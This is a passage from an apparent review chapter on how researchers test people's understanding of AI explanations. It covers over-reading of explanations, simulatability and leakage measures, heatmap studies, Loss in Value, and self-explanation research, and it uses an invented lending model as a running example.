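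Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and patient:

- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a map of how one patient's prediction changes with two of the features
- a counterfactual giving the smallest change that would reverse the prediction
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with a table of weights

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer", and gave their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. One statement was in scope and the other was not. The bar chart, for example, showed whether the model used a patient's insulin level, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk.

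In-scope scores were 85% for the map, 68% for the bar chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the model itself. People did much worse on the out-of-scope statements. They did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to read too much into explanations they find easy to understand. The best evidence comes from comparing the map with the counterfactual. In the decision-tree version of the study, both were tested with the same out-of-scope statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in the patient's result. Across both versions, people understood the map far better than the counterfactual but were significantly less likely to notice that it didn't show whether the out-of-scope statement was true.

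The model itself doesn't fit the pattern. It had the lowest in-scope score, yet people over-read it about as often as they did the map and the bar chart, with no statistically significant difference. The pattern didn't hold across participants either. Those who did well on the in-scope statements were not significantly better or worse at spotting the out-of-scope ones. The study shows that understanding an explanation's contents doesn't protect people from over-reading it, but it is weaker evidence that easy explanations cause more over-reading.

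The answer options could also produce part of the pattern. Someone who finds the counterfactual confusing may choose "cannot infer" to mean "I don't know". That answer is wrong for every in-scope statement and right for every out-of-scope one, so confusion alone would lower one score and raise the other. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.875 of the eight statements, so they weren't using it as a default, but this average doesn't show whether they chose it more often for the harder explanations. Adding a separate "I don't know" option would help to distinguish confused readers from careful ones.

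Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had over-read an explanation. People who judged an in-scope statement correctly were more confident than those who got it wrong. For out-of-scope statements, the people who got it wrong were more confident, although the difference was statistically significant for only two of the explanations, the bar chart and the model itself.

### Correcting the mistakes

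In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) investigated how people read too much into explanations and what helps them stop. They first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. A neural network gave each application for a higher credit limit a score from 0 to 100, and applicants needed 50 for approval. The interviewees studied three explanations of one applicant's score of 31: the feature contributions, a counterfactual and a set of *what-if charts*. A what-if chart (technically, an individual conditional expectation plot) shows how one applicant's score would change if a single feature changed and the others stayed the same.

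The interviewees answered questions using one explanation at a time. All nine correctly identified the most important features from the contributions, but four also assumed the contributions showed whether raising a feature would raise or lower the score. Seven thought the features in the counterfactual must be the most important. All nine tried to rank the features from the shape of the what-if charts, for instance by assuming that the feature with the steepest curve influenced the score most.

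The invented lender illustrates the last mistake. Each missed payment lowers the score by five points and each year in the job raises it by one, so the line for missed payments is steeper. But for an applicant with one missed payment and 15 years in the job, the missed payment contributes nothing compared with the average, while the time in the job contributes +12.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*. The explanations leave out details of how they were produced, which readers need in order to know which conclusions they support. The interviewees filled the gaps with plausible assumptions instead of concluding that information was missing.

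Giving the interviewees more information did not reliably help. When they saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to stick with a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. They then tried a chatbot that answered their questions with a suitable explanation. One person read about the feature contributions but still believed that the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had provided the right information but had not explained what was wrong with this person's original inference.

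Xuan and colleagues therefore built a new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It works out what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can provide it. If not, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. This design follows research on *refutation texts*, which correct a misconception by naming it, explaining why it is wrong and giving a better alternative.

An online study of Navigator had 316 participants, each of whom saw either contributions or a what-if chart. One group received only the explanation and a brief note on what it shows. Another also used a limited chatbot that explained why the explanation couldn't answer a question but did not offer a different explanation. A third group used the full Navigator. Everyone first practised on two applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered five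 questions about each of two new applicants, with the explanation in view but without the chatbot. Four of these ten questions were in scope and six were out of scope.

| Questions answered correctly | Brief note only | Chatbot that states limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, in scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Contributions, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| What-if chart, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

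The full Navigator also raised in-scope scores on the what-if chart by 13.4 percentage points. Most questions had three or four options, so someone guessing at random would have ticked "cannot tell" about a quarter of the time. With only the brief note, people did about as well as chance on the out-of-scope questions about contributions, and worse than chance on those about the what-if chart, because many believed that the chart gave them an answer.

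Using the chatbots did more than make people tick "cannot tell" more often, because that alone would have lowered their scores on the in-scope questions. The overall scores are less reliable. For contributions, Xuan and colleagues report 49.3% with the note and 76.0% with the full Navigator, but the separate scores combine to 44.3% and 71.6%.

People found the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, even though their exam scores differed greatly. Those who used the limited chatbot rated the contributions as less detailed than those who had only the note did. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot made them more aware of what was missing.

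It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the chatbots' answers, because some of it may have come from practising for the exam. Both chatbots came with an introduction in which people were told to look for what the explanation could and could not show, and were given suggested questions much like those in the exam. One suggestion was to find out whether improving the applicant's on-time payment rate would increase their score, and one exam question was about what would happen if a given feature increased. People in the chatbot groups also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for those who had only the note.

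The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because both groups saw the same suggestions and spent similar amounts of time chatting (6.4 and 7.4 minutes). The group with the full Navigator still scored 16.0 points higher on out-of-scope questions about contributions and 26.3 points higher on those about the what-if chart. This is good evidence that showing a suitable second explanation helps people recognise the limits of the first, at least when the chatbot also explains those limits. The evidence that a second explanation alone would not be enough comes only from the nine interviews, because the online study had no group that received one without being told about the limits.

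A stricter test would keep some types of question out of the practice session. For example, the lender could let applicants practise answering which features mattered most, then test whether they know that the contributions don't show what to change. Applicants who had learned what contributions mean should be able to answer this, but those who had only memorised the practice answers might not. It would also help to have someone who hasn't seen the training material write the exam.

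### What a good score can miss

Some questions require little more than finding a number. Asked what lowered A's score most, a reader can look for the most negative number and answer "missed payments" without knowing that −5 is a comparison with the average applicant. Taking the letter away before the exam would make this harder, but it would also turn the exam into a test of memory, whereas applicants would normally have the letter when deciding what to do.

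Questions about new cases expose this better, which is one reason researchers ask people to predict what the AI will do. Asking readers to explain in their own words can also reveal a wrong reason behind a right answer. People can answer even an out-of-scope question from memory if they have memorised a rule such as "contributions never tell you what to change". The examiner can check for this by mixing in letters that do contain the missing information, so that the rule sometimes gives the wrong answer.

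Scores may also reflect skills people had before they saw the explanation. Xuan and colleagues (2023) found that participants with more education scored higher on both in-scope and out-of-scope statements. If graduates happen to receive one letter more often than another, that letter may look better than it is.

The choice of questions can also affect which explanation appears to work best. One statement about the bar chart in the 2023 study only required people to see that the model ignored insulin. For the counterfactual, people read that the smallest change that would have made the result low risk was to a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 29. They then had to judge whether a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35 would have left the result the same. The correct answer is yes, but working it out takes more reasoning than reading a bar chart. The gap between 68% for the bar chart and 53%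 for the counterfactual may therefore be due as much to the questions as to the explanations. Xuan and colleagues piloted the questions to make them similarly difficult, but each explanation had only one in-scope statement, so one hard question can change the ranking.

Examiners also choose which topics to test. Every statement in the 2023 study was about features and their effects, which left out the wider questions that Schmude and colleagues' participants raised, such as who is responsible for the system. Someone could get full marks on such an exam and still not know whom to contact about a wrongful refusal.

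Records of what users ask can help examiners choose better topics. In the 2026 online study, Xuan and colleagues used a language model to sort participants' questions to the two chatbots, and it classed 77.5% as out of scope for the explanation on the screen. The most common out-of-scope questions about the contributions concerned what the applicant could change, while those about the what-if chart concerned which features mattered most. The suggested questions probably influenced what people asked, and the language model may have misclassified some of them. A lender could avoid the influence of suggested questions by basing the exam on questions that refused applicants send in on their own.

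## Predicting what the AI will do

In a prediction test, people say what the AI will output on cases they haven't seen, as Chromik and colleagues' participants did with borrowers. The researcher can easily mark the answers by running the AI on each case and comparing.

### Two kinds of prediction

In *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the test in four stages:

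1. People study 16 examples with the AI's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predict the AI's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the inputs from stage 2 a second time, still without explanations of those inputs.

Suppose one of the new inputs is applicant B, who earns £50,000, has missed two payments and has spent three years in the job. B scores 10 − 10 + 3 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. A user who looks only at income will predict approval, because B earns more than the average applicant. A's feature contributions could correct this mistake if the user knows the average applicant's figures. Two missed payments lowered A's score by five points, so they should lower B's by five too. Earning £10,000 less than average lowered A's score by two points, so earning £10,000 more should raise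 B's by about two, which is too little to make up for the missed payments.

In *counterfactual simulation*, the researcher takes a case whose output the person already knows, changes something in the input, and asks what the AI would do now. Applicant A scored 1 and the lender refused the loan, but if A earned £60,000, the score would be 12 − 10 + 5 = 7 and the lender would approve it. Someone who has read the general description knows that more income would raise the score, but not whether the increase would be enough for approval. Someone who has read that the missed payments were the main reason for the refusal may wrongly predict another one. In Hase and Bansal's version, people make these predictions once without an explanation of the original case and once with one.

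Some researchers use the same name for a different task. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tests whether users can change an attribute to get a different output, which is close to what Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. Hase and Bansal instead test whether people can predict the output, because this is easier to do on a large scale. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also uses prediction to test language models' explanations.

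Either test yields a *simulatability gain*:

simulatability gain = prediction accuracy with explanations − prediction accuracy without them

If people predict 12 of 20 decisions correctly without explanations and 15 of 20 with them, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gain of 15 percentage points. Accuracy without explanations can be measured in the same people beforehand, as in Hase and Bansal's study, or in a separate group. By the second round of that study, people have also studied the examples twice, so Hase and Bansal go too far in attributing any improvement to the explanations alone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) criticise the design for this reason in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* and put different people in each condition.

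Unlike the lender's exam, these tests have no "cannot tell" option. Hase and Bansal made people answer every question because an explanation that applies to only a few cases would seem more helpful than it is if people could skip the rest.

### The right answer and the AI's answer

People may predict what the AI should do instead of what it will do. Someone who thinks B would repay the loan may predict approval without considering the lender's formula. People who do this will score well when the AI is usually right. One of Hase and Bansal's neural networks used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time. A participant who knew everyone's true income but nothing about the network would have matched its output on about 83% of randomly chosen records.

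Hase and Bansal prevented this by choosing equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. On such a set, someone who always gives the true answer matches the AI only half the time, no better than guessing. They also balanced the counterfactual test so that half of the changes left the output unchanged, and they checked beforehand that participants understood the balancing.

Half of the cases in a balanced test are mistakes by the AI, far more than users would meet in practice, so a person who correctly predicts 70% of the outputs on it might do better or worse on ordinary cases. The gain on such a test is evidence that people learned something about the AI, but the lender can't infer from it how often applicants would correctly predict the AI's everyday decisions.

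Researchers can also choose a subject that participants know nothing about. In one experiment, Colin and colleagues used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. Few online workers could have named the right family, so participants had to rely mostly on the AI's behaviour.

### Explanations that give the output away

A prediction test also fails to measure understanding if the explanation reveals the answer, a problem researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a user must predict the lender's decision on applicant B and is told, "The two missed payments were the main reason for the refusal." The user will correctly predict a refusal but may still have no idea what the lender would do with the next applicant.

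In Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, people saw an explanation of the same case they had to predict. Hase and Bansal point out that this makes the task trivial for many methods, such as LIME, whose explanations include the model's predicted probability. Colin and colleagues imagine an extreme method whose "explanation" is just the prediction in code. People using it would get a perfect score without learning how the model works. The simplest remedy is to explain some cases and test people on others, which both teams did.

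That remedy doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether written reasons shed light on the case they were written for. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a correction for this situation. An observer predicts each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the observer is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The researcher then works out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and takes the plain average of the two:

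leakage-adjusted simulatability = (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases) / 2

Suppose an observer predicts 100 of the lender's decisions, and the written reasons give away 80 of them.

| Reasons give the decision away? | Cases | Right from the application alone | Right from application and reasons | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | +35 points |
| No | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |
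| All cases | 100 | 60 (60%) | 86 (86%) | +26 points |

The unadjusted gain is 26 points, but the adjusted score is (35 − 10) / 2 = 12.5, because the letters that did not announce the decision made the observer's predictions slightly worse.

Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Their tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and judging how one sentence relates to another. Given one model's explanations for the second task, the observer predicted 93.7% of the model's outputs, but the adjusted score was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't reveal the output tended to mislead the observer.

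A good explanation can leak the answer, since it is hard to justify an answer without hinting at it. People's own explanations gave away the answer about 85% of the time on the everyday questions and 97% on the sentence task. But such high rates cause problems for the adjustment. At 97%, the three cases in every hundred that don't leak get half the weight, so the score depends heavily on a few cases. The gain on leaking cases can also still come from reading off the answer. If the explanation alone gives away the answer, the observer will usually be right whatever else it contains, so the gain mostly reflects how hard the case was to predict without it. Reporting the gains on leaking and non-leaking cases separately is more informative.

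The observer in these experiments was a language model. Three of the researchers also acted as observers on 600 cases, which took 1,800 predictions. Their judgements of leakage agreed fairly well with the language model's (a rank correlation of 0.53), but their judgements of which explanations helped agreed less well (0.29). The scores are therefore an uncertain guide to how much the explanations would help human readers.

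### Explanations of text and tables

Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation on two tasks. In one, a neural network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other used the census records. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which made 39 tests and 2,166 predictions in total. The table gives the gains in percentage points. It divides the same predictions in two ways, first by type of data and then by type of test.

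| Explanation | What people saw | Reviews | Census | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most important features, with weights | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output rarely changes | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step changes that reverse the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
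| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant. LIME helped people predict the census model, and similar cases helped them in the counterfactual test. Even these estimates are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2 to 20 points for LIME and about 1 to 18 for similar cases. If no explanation helped, about one of the 20 comparisons would still be expected to reach significance by chance.

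The explanations in the other 18 results may still have helped. Each combination of method and task had about four tests, so the study could easily have missed a gain of five points. Forward simulation may also have partly tested memory, since people couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Hase and Bansal suggest that similar cases may help only when people see them next to the input, as they did in the counterfactual test.

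One test item shows that an accurate explanation can fail to help with a prediction. The model classified this sentence as positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." The researchers' program changed several words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the output became negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 people predicted this. Anchor's rule was that the output would stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present, so it didn't apply to a sentence without the word. Similarly, a counterfactual about missed payments doesn't help Applicant A decide whether to ask for more pay.

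Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system reached its output. The composite explanation had the second-highest average rating on both tasks, but it raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on census records. For individual predictions about reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes both no relationship and a modest one, so a larger study was needed. Baer and colleagues compared ratings with predictions again in 2026.

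### Heatmaps

Many explanations of image classifiers are heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Colin and colleagues tested six methods of making them on online workers. Each person studied five images with the AI's outputs, predicted its output on seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with new examples. They could look back at the examples while predicting, so the test relied less on memory than Hase and Bansal's did. The analyses covered 723 people who passed the screening, about 30 for each condition in each of three experiments:

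- *Huskies and wolves*: the AI had learned to tell the animals apart by the background, such as snow or grass.
- *Leaves*: the AI distinguished the two plant families by details such as veins and edges.
- *Foxes*: the AI often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the images shown were ones it had got wrong.

These are the average accuracies over the three rounds, with the most successful method in each experiment:

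| Experiment | No heatmap | Best heatmap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 82.5% (Grad-CAM) | +20.9 points |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 85.0% (SmoothGrad) | +9.8 points |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% (Saliency) | +0.1 points |

Picking the best of six methods slightly overstates how much they help, but three of the six significantly improved predictions in each of the first two experiments. None did so for the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that helped significantly with both the dogs and the leaves. Grad-CAM was very successful with the dogs, but it had no significant effect with the leaves and came last of the six with the foxes.

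Colin and colleagues report their results as a ratio of accuracies, which they call Utility. For Grad-CAM and the huskies it is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34. The same gain in percentage points produces a larger ratio when people start from a lower accuracy. A 15-point gain from 60% to 75% gives 1.25, while one from 80% to 95% gives 1.19. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing whether each one reports a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

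Colin and colleagues think heatmaps fail when people need to know what the AI detected, not only where. When a heatmap highlights the snow behind a husky, people can learn nearly everything about that classifier from it, but when it highlights a fox's ear, they can't tell whether the AI reacted to the ear's shape, size or colour. Their evidence is that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is convincing for the foxes, but it rests on three experiments that differed in many other ways.

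One group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the AI. This tested whether any heatmap would help by making people pay more attention. Compared with people who saw no heatmap, this group was about 3 points less accurate with the huskies, 4 points less accurate with the foxes and 2 points more accurate with the leaves. These results support the conclusion that extra attention doesn't account for the large gains, but the differences are too small and inconsistent to support Colin and colleagues' stronger conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

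They also compared the gains with a common measure of faithfulness, which is how far the AI's confidence falls when the highlighted pixels are deleted. The methods that scored best on this measure were not the most useful to people, and in the first two experiments they were among the least useful. A developer who chose a heatmap by its faithfulness score alone might choose one that people learn little from.

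### Reports and dialogues

The way people receive an explanation can matter even when the content is the same. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested this with another model that predicted income from census records. One group got a written report with all the explanations of a case. The other got the same information from a chatbot by clicking on questions, such as which attributes had the biggest impact or what would have to change for a different output.

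Participants first predicted the model's outputs from intuition. In the learning phase they predicted a case, saw the output and the explanations, and then predicted a slightly altered version. Finally they repeated the first test. The groups did about equally well at the start, but the chatbot group did significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). Based on the published statistic, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they felt they understood the model.

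This is good evidence for the dialogue over the report, although the exclusions may have biased the comparison. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified a final prediction by "Work Life Balance", an attribute the researchers had added at random and the explanations always ranked as least important. They meant this as a check on attention, but people could also fail it by misunderstanding the explanations. If the report confused more people than the dialogue did, excluding them would make the report look better than it was, and the real gap between the groups could be larger than the published one. The other exclusions might have had the opposite effect.

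The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much people learned in total from either format. At least 15 of the 53 chatbot users did no better in the final test than in the first. Those who improved most asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single attribute changed, and often began by asking which attributes mattered most. But people chose their own questions, and the more diligent ones may have both asked more and learned more, so these results don't justify recommending this order to everyone. Both the most and the least improved users rated the single-attribute explanations as the least useful.

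### How wrong a prediction is

Marking predictions as right or wrong works well when the AI can only approve or refuse a loan, but badly when it has many options. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to predict an AI agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares, where four in a row won. On four successive questions, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people named the right square. Three questions were so hard and one so easy that scores could hardly differ between people who had seen different explanations.

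Most of the wrong answers were plausible. On the second question, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which was among the agent's four highest-rated moves. Marking answers only as right or wrong gives these people the same score as someone who chose the worst square.

*Loss in Value* measures how far off a prediction was by the AI's own estimates:

loss in value = AI's value for the option it chose − AI's value for the option the person predicted

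Suppose the lender has money for only one loan and gives it to the applicant with the highest score. The four applicants score 9, 6, 3 and −3. A user who correctly predicts that the first applicant will get the loan has a loss of zero. A user who predicts the second has a loss of 9 − 6 = 3, and one who predicts the last has a loss of 9 − (−3) = 12.

Koujalgi and colleagues also propose *Loss in Rank*, which counts how many places the prediction was below the top of the AI's list. In the example the losses are 1 and 3. Ranks are useful when the AI's values have no clear meaning, but they don't show how close those values were. On the first question in the board game, the agent rated its best move at 0.2118 and the second-best at 0.2009. On the second question the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the second-best move gives a Loss in Rank of 1 both times, but the loss in value is about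 four times as large on the second question (0.0427 compared with 0.0109).

The new measures made little difference to the study's conclusions. When answers were marked right or wrong, there were no significant differences between the eight groups, which saw different combinations of explanations. Loss in Rank showed one significant difference, on the first question, where people who saw a particular pair of explanations did worse than the rest. Koujalgi and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with 124 people and only four options, and found no significant differences. Partial credit can reveal differences that right-or-wrong marking misses, but not when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

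Measuring prediction was more informative in a study of a similar game with 69 people who had no background in AI. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2024) compared the original explanations with a version the developers had redesigned for people who solve problems in different ways. The redesign added, among other things, a list of the agent's top five moves with their scores. People who used the redesigned version described the agent's behaviour better in their own words, but their predictions did not improve and may have got worse.

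Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, looked for the reason in the 17 predictions each person made over three games. Right-or-wrong marking showed a visible difference between the two versions on only one prediction, while Loss in Value showed one on six. The top-five list seems to explain these six differences. On three of the six predictions, the game was continuing much as before, so a move from the agent's previous list was usually a good prediction. On the other three, the latest move had changed the game and made the list out of date, but people who had the list still picked from it significantly more often than people who had never seen it. People could use the list to make good predictions without understanding why the agent preferred those moves.

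The redesign also affected people differently depending on how they approached technology. Users counted as cautious if they had at least three of five traits, such as avoiding risks with technology, having less confidence than their peers and preferring to learn step by step, and as adventurous if they had fewer. The new explanations helped both groups on one move and harmed both on another, especially the adventurous users. On a third move they helped the cautious users and made no difference to the adventurous ones, and on a fourth they disadvantaged only the cautious users. Women's predictions were significantly closer to the agent's choices than men's with both versions, a difference that marking predictions as right or wrong had not shown.

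Most of these differences come from reading charts, not from statistical tests. With 17 predictions, two versions and several ways of dividing 69 people, some visible gaps will be due to chance. Hamid and colleagues' evidence supports using Loss in Value to find problems that a new study can then test. It gives weaker support to their claim that Loss in Value is a more accurate measure than marking predictions right or wrong. The outdated list is a good candidate for a new study because the pattern of people's choices fits the proposed cause.

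Researchers who use Loss in Value can also, once again, mistake knowing the right answer for knowing the AI's answer. If the agent plays well, a skilled player who has learned nothing about it will tend to pick moves that it rates highly, and so have a low loss. Researchers could check for this by asking people which move they would make themselves before asking them to predict the agent's. If the two answers are nearly always the same, a low loss may show only that the person is good at the game.

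## Self-explanation by users

A person may predict the lender's decisions correctly without being able to say how the lender makes them. A researcher can check by asking the person to explain this in their own words. But people also learn by explaining things to themselves, so the request can change the understanding it is meant to measure. Psychologists first studied self-explanation as a way of learning, and their experiments suggest how large that change can be.

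### Physics students and worked examples

*Self-Explanations* (Chi, Bassok and colleagues, 1989) reports a study of eight people who learned mechanics from a physics textbook. None had taken physics at college. They spent 8 to 29 hours in the laboratory over several weeks, and had to master three background chapters before starting the one on forces. In that chapter they studied three worked examples. After every line, the researchers invited them to explain what they understood, but the participants often said nothing.

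Worked examples leave a lot for the reader to explain. In one, a block hangs from strings that meet in a knot, and students are told to treat the knot as "the body" but not why. They have to work out for themselves that all the forces they need act on the knot, and that these add up to zero because the knot isn't moving.

*Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994), the follow-up study, reports that in the original study the four students who were best at solving problems afterwards averaged 82% and had given 15.3 explanations per example. The other four averaged 46% and had given 2.8.

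The researchers sorted the students by their final scores and did not make anyone explain more or less, so the large gap may exist because students who already understand more have more to say.

### Asking people to explain

The 1994 study dealt with this by telling some participants to explain what they read. The participants, 24 eighth-graders aged about 13 or 14 who had never taken biology, read 101 sentences about the human circulatory system, each on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen had to explain every sentence aloud after reading it, while the other ten read the whole passage twice.

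Students answered questions before and after reading the passage. They could answer the easiest questions, such as what haemoglobin transports, from one sentence in the passage. The hardest required knowledge that the passage did not state. For example, students had to work out why the pulmonary vein has no valve, or how a snake bite on the ankle can kill someone quickly if the venom paralyses muscles. They could look back at the passage during the final test.

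Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the students who explained and 22 among those who reread. On the two hardest types of question, the gains were 22.6 points for the explainers and 12.5 for the rereaders. All the students who explained the most ended up with a correct mental model of the circulatory system, but many of the others did not.

Some of the difference may have come from extra study time. Chi and colleagues intended the second reading to even out the time, but the explainers spent an average of 2 hours 5 minutes on the passage and the rereaders 1 hour 6 minutes. The researchers also stopped the explainers at 22 points to ask what a part of the system was for. Many of the hardest questions depended on working out the purpose of a part, so these prompts may have shown students what to look for. The explainers also had slightly higher scores on a school achievement test, but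 adjusting for this did not remove their advantage.

Later research makes it unlikely that the benefit was a fluke. In the meta-analysis *Inducing Self-Explanation*, Bisra and colleagues (2018) combined 69 comparisons from 64 research reports and found that learners prompted to self-explain scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher than unprompted learners. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of the unprompted ones. This average covers many subjects and tasks, so the lender can't use it to predict how much a prompt would help someone reading a loan letter.

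Self-explanation may help people learn because they work out the explanation themselves, or only because it gives them an explanation they would otherwise lack. LearnLab, a centre for research on learning, notes in its *Hausmann Study* that early experiments compared self-explanation with no explanation at all, so students might have learned just as much from a good explanation written by someone else. LearnLab's preliminary results suggested that self-explanation worked better than an instructor's explanations. If that holds for AI systems, improving the lender's letter may help applicants less than asking them to explain the current letter to themselves.

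### How explaining could help

One proposed mechanism is that explaining fills gaps. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, a further analysis of the physics students, describes how they built general knowledge that completed their understanding of the principles. The biology passage left many gaps, as it stated the purpose of only 11 of the 22 parts it discussed. One student read that the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The student concluded that the septum is "like a wall" and keeps the blood from mixing, neither of which the text stated.

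Explaining can also correct a mistaken mental model. A common false belief about the heart is that blood can pass through the septum, and someone who has worked out that the septum is a wall has a reason to drop that belief. Similarly, applicant A may believe that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment. The letter with similar cases mentions someone who missed a payment and still got the loan. A could read about this case without noticing the conflict, but would find it hard to explain the case without changing their mind.

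People may also notice what they can't explain. In the 1989 study, the more successful students were better at recognising when they hadn't understood something. The others later relied heavily on the examples when solving problems. An applicant who tries to explain why their income contributed −2 may realise that they don't know what it is being compared with. In experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth, the same discovery lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, but an applicant who still has the letter can reread it to look for the answer.

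### When explaining goes wrong

Self-explanation is meant to take people beyond the text, but that is also how they read too much into an explanation. The student who compared the septum to a wall filled a gap in the text with common sense, which happened to be right. Common sense is a less reliable guide to an AI system. The classifier in Colin and colleagues' experiment told huskies from wolves by the background, but someone who tried to explain its outputs without a heatmap would probably talk about ears and muzzles. Xuan and colleagues' interviewees filled the gaps in the credit explanations with plausible assumptions, many of them wrong.

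Explaining can entrench a mistake when a rule has exceptions. In two experiments reported in *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013), people learned to sort things into categories. Those who had to explain looked for broad patterns, which hindered their learning when the patterns didn't always hold. Suppose a user hears about three loan refusals, all of people with missed payments, and explains them by saying that the lender never accepts anyone with a missed payment. If the user then hears of an approval that breaks this rule, they may be tempted to dismiss it as an error and keep their explanation.

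Some people may also know too little to explain anything. LearnLab's *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?* predicts that poorly prepared students would learn more from ready-made explanations, but the analysis was not yet complete. The prediction is plausible for loan applicants, because someone who doesn't know what a contribution is can't learn much by trying to explain why one is negative.

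Feedback should reduce these risks, because a wrong self-explanation does less harm if someone corrects it. With an AI system, the correction has to be based on what the system actually does rather than what a sensible person would expect it to do.

### A scorecard for the support a system offers

The psychology experiments used textbooks, which people can only read, but an AI system can also offer examples, tools and answers to questions. *Scorecard for Self-Explaining Capabilities of AI Systems* (Klein, Hoffman and Mueller, 2021) proposed a way to appraise how well such systems help users explain the systems to themselves. "Self-explaining" in the title refers to this activity by users, not to systems that write accounts of their own behaviour.

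*Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023) presents a revised version with seven levels, plus a null level for systems that give no explanation. The lending examples in this table are invented.

| Level | What the lender might offer | What A can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Null | A refusal without reasons | Guess |
| 1. Surface features | A list of the three features it uses | See what the system looked at |
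| 2. Successes | Approved applicants who repaid their loans | Think of rules that would fit these cases |
| 3. Failures | Approved applicants who did not repay | Rule out some of those ideas and see that the system makes mistakes |
| 4. AI reasoning | The formula and the score needed for approval | Work out why a decision followed from the figures |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | An account of why the formula approved someone who could not repay, such as that it ignores other debts | Anticipate similar mistakes |
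| 6. Exploration | A tool for changing the figures and seeing the new decision | Make predictions and test them |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A system that improves its model and explanations in response to A's feedback | Correct the system while it corrects A's mental model |

The levels are ranked but not evenly spaced, so Level 6 is not twice as good as Level 3. A system is scored at the highest level that any part of its explanation reaches, even if it offers nothing at some of the lower levels.

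This scoring rule can produce strange rankings. One program in the 2023 paper described how a loan applicant's figures would have to change for a different decision, and it scored 6. By that standard, telling A only that one missed payment instead of two would have changed the decision ranks above giving A the complete formula, which scores 4. Yet A could use the formula to work out that counterfactual and every other one.

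A high level on the scorecard does not guarantee that users understand the system. In a 2023 study by Xuan and colleagues, people understood a chart of important features (Level 1) better than a counterfactual (Level 6). Harder questions may explain the gap, but the result is still a reason not to treat the scorecard as a measure of learning. The scorecard ranks the support a system offers, and a developer can score a system before any user has seen it.

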